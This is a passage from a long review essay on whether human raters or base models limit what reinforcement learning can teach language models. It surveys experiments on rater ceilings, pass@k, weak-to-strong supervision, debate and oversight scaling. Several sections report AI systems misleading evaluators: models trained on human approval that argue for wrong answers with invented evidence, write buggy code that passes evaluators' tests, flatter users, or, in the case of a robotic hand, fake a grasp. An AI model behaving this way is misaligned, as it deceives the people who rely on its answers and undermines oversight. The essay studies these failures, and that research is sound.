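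The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator and the original model's did not, although the trained model's passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original's passed 58%. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness as a control, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

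Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious flaw in the question-answering runs. The training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

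They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer base model that reasoned step by step. This time, both the language model and the reward model received the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they truncated the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not retest the other two setups or repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were truncated, and the effect on the results is unknown.

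Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with little time cannot check a long article, and that many companies truncate their training inputs.

The defence is reasonable for the reward model, since a test of the rater ceiling needs a judge who cannot see everything. It doesn't justify truncating the language model's input, which would have made correct answers difficult under any reward. The original experiment therefore doesn't show that human judgement limited accuracy, though the human results still show that optimisation can make wrong answers much more persuasive. The corrected run doesn't refute the rater ceiling either, because its reward model had the passage it needed to check the answer.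 Neither team reports results for the most informative combination, a language model with the whole passage and a judge without it.

An older robotics experiment cited by Casper and colleagues comes closer. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it looked as if it was grasping, and people rewarded this because they could not tell the difference. The behaviour matches the rater ceiling exactly, but Casper and colleagues class such cases as tractable because the raters lacked information, not the ability to judge. A second camera angle might have given them enough information, and AI-written critiques might do the same for people judging a long argument.

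Their survey also gives an example of the problem Silver and Sutton worry about, which more information about the raters' choices would not fix. Strategy A is always worth 1. Strategy B is worth 10, but raters notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it at zero. A wins 60% of comparisons, so RLHF favours A, even though the raters' own average score for B is 4.

### Sycophancy

Casper and colleagues divide the problems with RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones, and they place sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in both groups. They consider it tractable when a model panders to the biases of particular raters, since a developer can choose and train raters differently, but fundamental when a model exploits the fact that people can be misled at all. They add that base models are sycophantic too, and that it is unclear how much of the behaviour RLHF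 causes.

The best-known case in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had weakened the influence of its main reward. Chandna and colleagues stress that this kind of feedback differs from the judgements of paid annotators. They accept that optimising for users' approval has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF does so.

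The GPT-4o episode was a failure of setup more than a limit on what people can recognise, since users noticed the flattery quickly and OpenAI could remove it. Their quick clicks did not reflect what they objected to after more thought. Most users click soon after reading an answer, before they have acted on it, so a click on a piece of advice is still a prejudgement by Silver and Sutton's test. A grounded version would ask users weeks later whether the advice had worked, which is slower, and impossible where nobody can trace the result back to the advice.

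## Experiments with automatically checked rewards

If human judgement holds AI systems back, training them with automatically checked rewards should let them outperform the best humans. This has happened in board games. The evidence for language models is less clear, partly because any limit set by the base model would apply whether the rewards came from people or from automatic checks.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof

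DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, began with only the rules and random moves. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses those outputs to look ahead, and it usually picks better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the actual winner, which improves the next search. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

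This result is weaker evidence against RLHF than it may seem. AlphaGo Zero and the older AlphaGo both learned from wins and losses, and neither had raters score its moves. AlphaGo Zero differed in using no human examples and having an improved network. The result does show that a system can go far beyond the best people when it is rewarded for the outcome itself. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Experts had presumably underrated those strategies, since they weren't already using them, so rewarding moves by expert ratings might well have trained the system not to use them.

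AlphaProof applied reinforcement learning to mathematics. It writes proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker verifies every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated another 100 million by working with the checker. It was the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it needed human work to get started, but most of its practice came from its own attempts.

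### Why games and formal proofs are favourable cases

Go gives a learner a useful signal from the first game. Two players who move at random still finish with a winner, whereas a program that writes random symbols will practically never produce a proof. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right because both sides are equally strong. Each wins about half the time, so every result carries about one bit of information. A learner that succeeds once in a million attempts gets about 0.00002 bits per attempt, so it needs about 47,000 attempts to collect one bit.

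The checks also take little computation and are very hard to fool. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the rules of Go determine the winner of every game. Unit tests are less reliable, because a program can pass them and still be wrong. Most kinds of work have no ready-made automatic check, and building one is difficult. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many loosely defined rewards.

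Yue and colleagues describe another difficulty, which remains even where a good check exists. A language model chooses among far more possible outputs than a Go program, so it can't start from random behaviour. Pretraining solves this by making most of the model's attempts sensible, but it also keeps them close to what the model already tends to write. Attempts that stray far from this are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

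### One attempt and many attempts

The base-model ceiling concerns which problems a model can solve at all, so researchers test it with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a base model has a success rate of 50% on 20 problems, 5% on another 60, and 0% on the last 20. Training raises its success rate to 95% on the first 20 problems and to 40% on 30 of the next 60, but the model stops solving the other 30.

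| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 31% |
| 8 | 40% | 49% |
| 64 | 78% | 50% |

The trained model solves more than twice as many problems as the base model on the first attempt, but from the 14th attempt onwards the base model has solved more in total.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Their mathematics tests covered base models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems.

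| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems but gained only three points on new ones, and its score with 256 attempts fell by more than four points. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had trained on each problem about 29 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small set too many times, and a larger set might have reduced it.

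The base model's advantage is also less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and the model trained with one of them, Reinforce++, scored about half a point higher than the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. That margin is too small to show that training created new abilities, but it does show that training doesn't always reduce coverage.

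GRPO, the algorithm in many of these experiments, shows why new solutions are hard to reach. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If one attempt in eight is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training makes the right one more probable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that if all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model's behavior and may stop it from ever producing the rare solution.

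### Right answers by luck

With enough attempts, a model can find the right answer without solving the problem. Yue and colleagues tested models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. A model's guesses are not random, and a rough idea of the answer's size makes a lucky guess more likely.

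Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the working on the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. They also found the same crossover in programming, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result.

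Still, people can miss errors when they read a model's working. Yue and colleagues display two base-model solutions as correct, but one contains two arithmetic errors. In a problem about the possessions of a town's residents, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the correct answer, 73. A researcher who chose this example by hand missed them, so larger checks could contain similar mistakes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* cites other work that assessed the reasoning as well as the answer and reached more favourable conclusions about RLVR.

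Very large values of $k$ also make the test less informative. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that any language model would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts, but they argue that 128 or 1,024 is a realistic number. For a user, 1,024 attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. On tasks without a checker, the success rate on the first attempt is usually what matters.

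### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The best-known attempt is ProRL, a 2025 project at the chip company NVIDIA. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps, which took 16,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). By their account, the NVIDIA researchers found that long training uncovers solution strategies the base model could not reach.

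NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run of similar length on a model of the same size, with 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Average first-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. To keep the model improving, the researchers regularly reset the reference point for the KL penalty. In the odds formula for the best possible model, each completed round multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so ten rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. The odds still start from those of the original model, so resets let training go further but can't produce a solution that the original model had no chance of giving.

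These gains don't settle the dispute, because they are first-attempt scores, which both sides expect to rise. The model had also already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1, and Yue and colleagues found that such imitation, called distillation, does raise a model's success rate at every number of attempts. NVIDIA's researchers also used R1 to filter the science problems. They began with 274,000 and kept about 25,000 for which R1's answer agreed with the textbook's, so the training set included no science problem that R1 had failed.

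### Combining old skills

On long tasks, it is hard to distinguish a new ability from better reliability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, so it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the proof 36% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, yet it can now do something that was out of reach in practice. However, attempts at the whole proof would almost never earn a reward at first, so the model has to learn from shorter problems.

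Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with invented rules for changing strings of letters. Their model first learned each rule separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of rules then taught it to apply new combinations, including some of more than two rules. This skill also transferred to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, reached a similar conclusion using an artificial grammar, where they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained.

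A less artificial example is Countdown, a game in which a player combines several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree in which every branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and produce tree shapes they had not practised. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult. Pass@k would not show any of this, because it counts solved problems without recording how the model solved them.

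Larger models show the same benefit on mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became part of the second, and tested models on chains of three. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with training that included pairs.

| Model size | Ordinary training | Training with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
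| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Other experiments were less successful. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but generally failed on problems that required combining two of them. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure on tasks about data structures, where practising the basic operations did not reliably help with tasks that combined them.

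The different training problems explain much of this disagreement. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for combining skills, whereas *OMEGA* and the data-structure study rewarded each skill separately and left the model to combine them by itself. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found a case that this doesn't explain. Its model practised chains of three to five algebra problems. Although it could solve each problem separately, it improved only if it had earlier seen worked examples of two-problem chains. One likely reason is that without those examples it almost never completed a chain, so there was little success to reinforce. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model does, provided that the base model or earlier training makes some initial successes possible.

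### Agents and teachers

Most of the experiments above had a model answer in one go. An agent that searches for information can do things that no number of separate guesses can match. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, it has to identify the director before it can search for that person. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured success as both the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt varied. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on 200 questions, with a search tool that covered ten paragraphs per question.

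On 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original on the first attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but moved ahead as the number of attempts grew, solving 81 questions within 64 attempts against the original's 77. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern.

But the evidence for a new ability is weak. The trained agent solved five questions that the original didn't and failed one that the original solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each agent solved three that the other didn't. Failing 64 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 1% success rate fails all 64 more than half the time. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as reweighting, in which training favours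 strategies that the original agent already used occasionally.

The comparison with imitation favors reinforcement learning more strongly. A third agent learned from expert solutions to the same 200 questions and solved only 73. It missed nine questions that the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved, and solved one that the other agent missed. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied, with about 15 different search sequences per question against 45 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved abilities that imitation removed, even if it added few new ones.

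A teacher can supply the missing start more directly, as in the 2026 curriculum study. It used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and in each of three rounds the teacher gave worked solutions to only about 20 problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The solutions more plausibly showed the models ways of working that let them earn some rewards on problems where they had earned none, since so few solutions can't have taught them much mathematics.

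### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined models' internal features during training. Most of the features that grew stronger concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around a formula. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% when the grader required the answer in the right format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when the grader ignored format. Artificially strengthening those features in the original model, without any training, produced about the same improvement.

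They also took 29 school mathematics problems that a model of the same size got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. This is consistent with the base-model ceiling, but the test was easy because the original model already solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts.

A few worked examples in the prompt gave the original model nearly all of the gain that reinforcement learning did on easy problems, but only about a third on harder ones. On the school problems in GSM8K, examples raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0%. On the competition problems in MATH-500, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. The rest of the gain on the harder problems might be new skill, or existing skill that a few examples can't bring out.

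Longer training also helped. Progress seemed to stop after a few hundred steps, but Du and colleagues traced this to the training schedule, which kept shrinking the updates. When they continued for another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, accuracy without regard to format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. An apparent ceiling in an experiment that stops early can therefore be the result of a badly chosen schedule.

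Nearly all the models in this dispute have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and many were trained for 2,000 steps or fewer. Frontier models are much larger and are trained on far more varied problems. Their base models probably solve a wider range of hard problems occasionally, which would give reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. Frontier models would therefore gain more from it, even if the base model does set a ceiling.

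### How far more compute goes

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to longer RLVR directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Unlike the loss in pretraining, success rates in RLVR followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, after the developer has used compute $C$. $R_0$ is the share at the start, $A$ is the upper limit, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In the main training recipe, $B$ was about 2, so the model gets 90% of the possible gain with three times the midpoint compute and 99% with ten times. More of the same training can then add only the remaining 1%.

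Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The fitted limit was 0.61, with an error margin of 0.02. DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours, on different chips, for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

However, changes to the setup raised the limit. One program generates the model's attempts and another calculates the updates, and small rounding differences between them can corrupt the training. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer to reduce these differences raised the limit from 0.52 to 0.61 in one version of the recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the limit. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter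 model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher limit.

The larger model's advantage fits both the parameter account and the base-model ceiling. The effect of better arithmetic fits neither, and it suggests that some published plateaus reflect engineering faults. The fitted limit can't settle the pass@k dispute, because it concerns average success, not the range of problems the model can solve. The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, models kept improving on those held-back problems after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks.

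### Training compute or thinking time

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning was already becoming a poor way to turn compute into ability. He compared two graphs OpenAI had published for its reasoning model o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each problem raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much training. Results for the later model o3 fitted the same trend.

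Part of the explanation is that the model gets little information from each attempt. In pretraining it learns from every token, whereas in RLVR it may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then receive a single mark, right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

The early gains still took little extra compute, because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, as they apparently were for xAI's Grok 4, another tenfold increase means the whole training run needs 5.5 times as much compute. Ord estimated that matching the gain from one generation of GPT models, which took about 100 times more pretraining, would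 take a million times more reinforcement learning, and concluded that this kind of scaling was near its practical end.

The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument. It combines several rough estimates, and Ord had to infer the scale because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its graphs. Khatri and colleagues found that both the efficiency of training and its upper limit depend on the recipe, so o1's slope may not hold for later methods. The two ways of using compute are also not independent, since, as Ord notes, reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of long reasoning, about 30 times as long in one comparison.

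Even at Ord's rates, more training can cost less than longer thinking. Ten times as much reinforcement learning gives roughly the same gain as three times as much thinking. For a model like Grok 4, the extra training would be a one-time cost of 4.5 times the original training budget. Tripling the thinking time would add twice the current cost of answering users for as long as the model is in service. Training is therefore cheaper if the developer expects to spend more than 2.25 times the original training budget on running the model at its current thinking time.

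Developers did keep spending, and SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grew to more than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell sharply that year, although Ord had assumed that progress from larger pretraining runs had stalled. The company's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Because both kinds of training improved together, these successes don't show how much the extra reinforcement learning contributed, or whether Ord's estimate of its cost still holds.

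## Experiments in which the supervisor is weaker than the model

To test the rater ceiling directly, researchers need a judge who is less able than the learner, and questions whose answers they know but the judge often doesn't. Human judges are expensive and researchers can't adjust their ability, so most use a small AI model in place of the human rater and a larger one as the learner.

### A small model as supervisor

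Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this design at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong. They train a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels, and train another copy on correct labels to measure how well the student could have done with a perfect supervisor.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

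$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which correctly named the object in 56.6% of photographs. A newer vision model got 64.2% right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the model trained on correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42%.

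If the supervisor's judgement were a strict ceiling, the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be zero. Burns and colleagues point out that it should be zero with unlimited data, because a student that fits the supervisor's labels perfectly also reproduces its errors. Students do better because they train on limited data and stop before they have copied all of those errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once.

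*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a theorem to the same effect. In an idealised setting where the student can represent the truth, its gain over the supervisor is at least as large as its error in reproducing the supervisor's labels. The theorem therefore guarantees no gain for a student that can copy every mistake. This is a reason for caution about human raters. Large models had trouble imitating the errors of small ones, but a model pretrained on human writing has had much practice at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes.

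### Language tasks and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The chess task was to find the best move in a puzzle. The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and the models learned it from data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

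| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | From almost 0 to above 40% | PGR falls | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Little change | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

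The confidence method made the most difference. It adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, so its PGR of 10% is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that weak raters will be enough. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. But the "correct" labels in this task were people's choices. The low PGR means that the student failed to pick up human preferences from a small model's poor imitation of them. It can't show whether a model would learn to judge better than people. Nobody trained a language model against the reward model either, so the result doesn't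 include any damage from over-optimisation.

### Better methods for learning from weak labels

Later work suggests that the 10% was partly due to a shortage of good methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a half-billion-parameter teacher supervised a 4-billion-parameter student in predicting chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, including one that trained the student to write critiques to help the teacher judge, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, which cost about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

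The agents had help that a real weak supervisor would lack. According to the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and the server would return a PGR calculated from the correct labels. The search for a method therefore used the correct labels, although the student's training did not. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

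Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's answers was right. They then trained the student only on the answers the network rated most likely to be right. In chess, the teacher solved 6.9% of test puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% after training on the teacher's filtered moves, compared with 39.9% after training on the same number of correct moves.

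The student did better when trained on the weaker model's filtered labels than on the official solutions. About 95% of the moves that survived the filter were correct, and the chess engine Stockfish rated some of the others as better than the official solution. The surviving moves also came from easier puzzles than average, so the student was learning from a small, accurate set of easy examples. The filter had been trained on puzzles with known solutions. The results were weaker in another family of models, where the largest student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

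Training a model on correct labels for easy problems doesn't always help it with hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with the weak teacher's answers as the reward. The teacher solved only about 4% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition. With the teacher's filtered answers, a 4-billion-parameter student improved from 10.9% to 22.0%, almost matching the 22.9% it reached with correct answers. It reached 19.6% with the teacher's unfiltered answers, so most of the improvement required neither filtering nor a reliable supervisor.

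This doesn't work for every model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards and rewards the models produced themselves. Some models quickly reached maximum reward by memorising, and gave right answers after reasoning that did not support them. To generalise from such rewards, models first had to learn from written-out reasoning, and more pretraining strengthened the effect.

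### Training without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor altogether. Their method has a pretrained model label a set of examples itself, and it looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{mutual predictability} - \text{number of contradictions}$$

Mutual predictability is how confidently the model predicts each label from all the others, measured as a sum of log probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If the labels mark which mathematical solutions are correct, a model that can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones can predict any label from the rest, which it can't do when the labels are random. The second term rules out contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same problem correct. The search starts from about eight random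 labels, then adds or revises one at a time.

The method worked as well as training on correct labels for judging mathematical correctness and common misconceptions. It beat training on human annotators' labels for judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. However, in that comparison one annotator labeled each training example, while a majority vote of four decided each test label, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding individual annotators' noise.

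The model most clearly outdid its would-be raters at guessing an author's gender from a blog post. Five people were right about 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time with no human labels, the same as with correct ones, and did worse when its prompt contained the people's own guesses. This counts against the view that a model needs capable raters, but it fits the idea of a rater ceiling well, since the human judgements lowered the model's accuracy. The evidence is thin, though, because the prompt contained only 48 human guesses, and 54% of them were right, barely better than chance.

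The same researchers trained a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labelled, and then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from the reward model of a larger Claude, not from people.

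The method fails if the model has no reason to think of the right concept. Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the model did no better than chance at picking the preferred poems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) reported subtler failures. They took pairs of mathematical solutions, one right and one wrong, picked one of the two at random, and said in the prompt that some character agreed with it. Several methods became much less accurate. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method handled these problems reliably, including those that learned from correct labels on easier tasks.

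These methods bring out whatever distinction is most prominent in the model. This weakness matters for discovery because a truth that most people reject is unlikely to be prominent in a model that learned from their writing.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

The supervisors in *Transcendence* were human chess players. Zhang and colleagues trained models on these players' games, and the models outplayed them, as the mathematical section described. The models were small, with 50 million parameters, and learned from the written record of moves in games on the website Lichess. They were given no board, no rules and no reward for winning.

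The improvement requires the players to make different errors, so that always playing the most common move avoids blunders that only a few of them make. Stockfish estimated that playing the most common move, rather than sampling moves in proportion to how often they are played, raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average. The gain exceeded five points in some positions, so much of the benefit came from a few critical positions.

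Zhang and colleagues suggest why games by players rated up to 1500 were too alike for a model to improve on them. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player isn't just a 2000-rated player who makes more of them, because 1500-rated players mostly share the same weaknesses.

They also say that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Abreu and colleagues note that their classification of ways a model can surpass its teachers leaves out the discovery of new skills. The chess result is therefore real but narrow evidence against a ceiling.

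### Helping the judge with debate

If raters limit what a model can learn, another remedy is to make them better at judging. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope each side will expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from a single AI adviser.

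*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, with participants who held mainstream or sceptical views of the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. The difference suggests that the opposition helped, not just the extra information. It also fits the earlier finding that training a single model to win approval can make its wrong answers more convincing.

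People who already knew the answer may seem to benefit from a debate, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) took account of what the judges believed beforehand. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a large gain that still left people wrong on more than four questions in ten. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that the benefit carried over.

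AI judges gave mixed results in a version of the analysis that did not adjust for prior beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The performance of AI judges matters because developers would need far more judgements than they could collect from people, and would probably use AI for most of them.

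A judge's verdicts affect what a model learns only if they become a training reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate produces better reward labels. A weak judge sees a problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, with or without an argument from a critic. The finding, as given in the title, is that debate helps. Together with the human experiments, this means that the rater ceiling isn't fixed, because what raters can recognise depends on the help they get.

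### As the gap in ability widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{overseen}} - R_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

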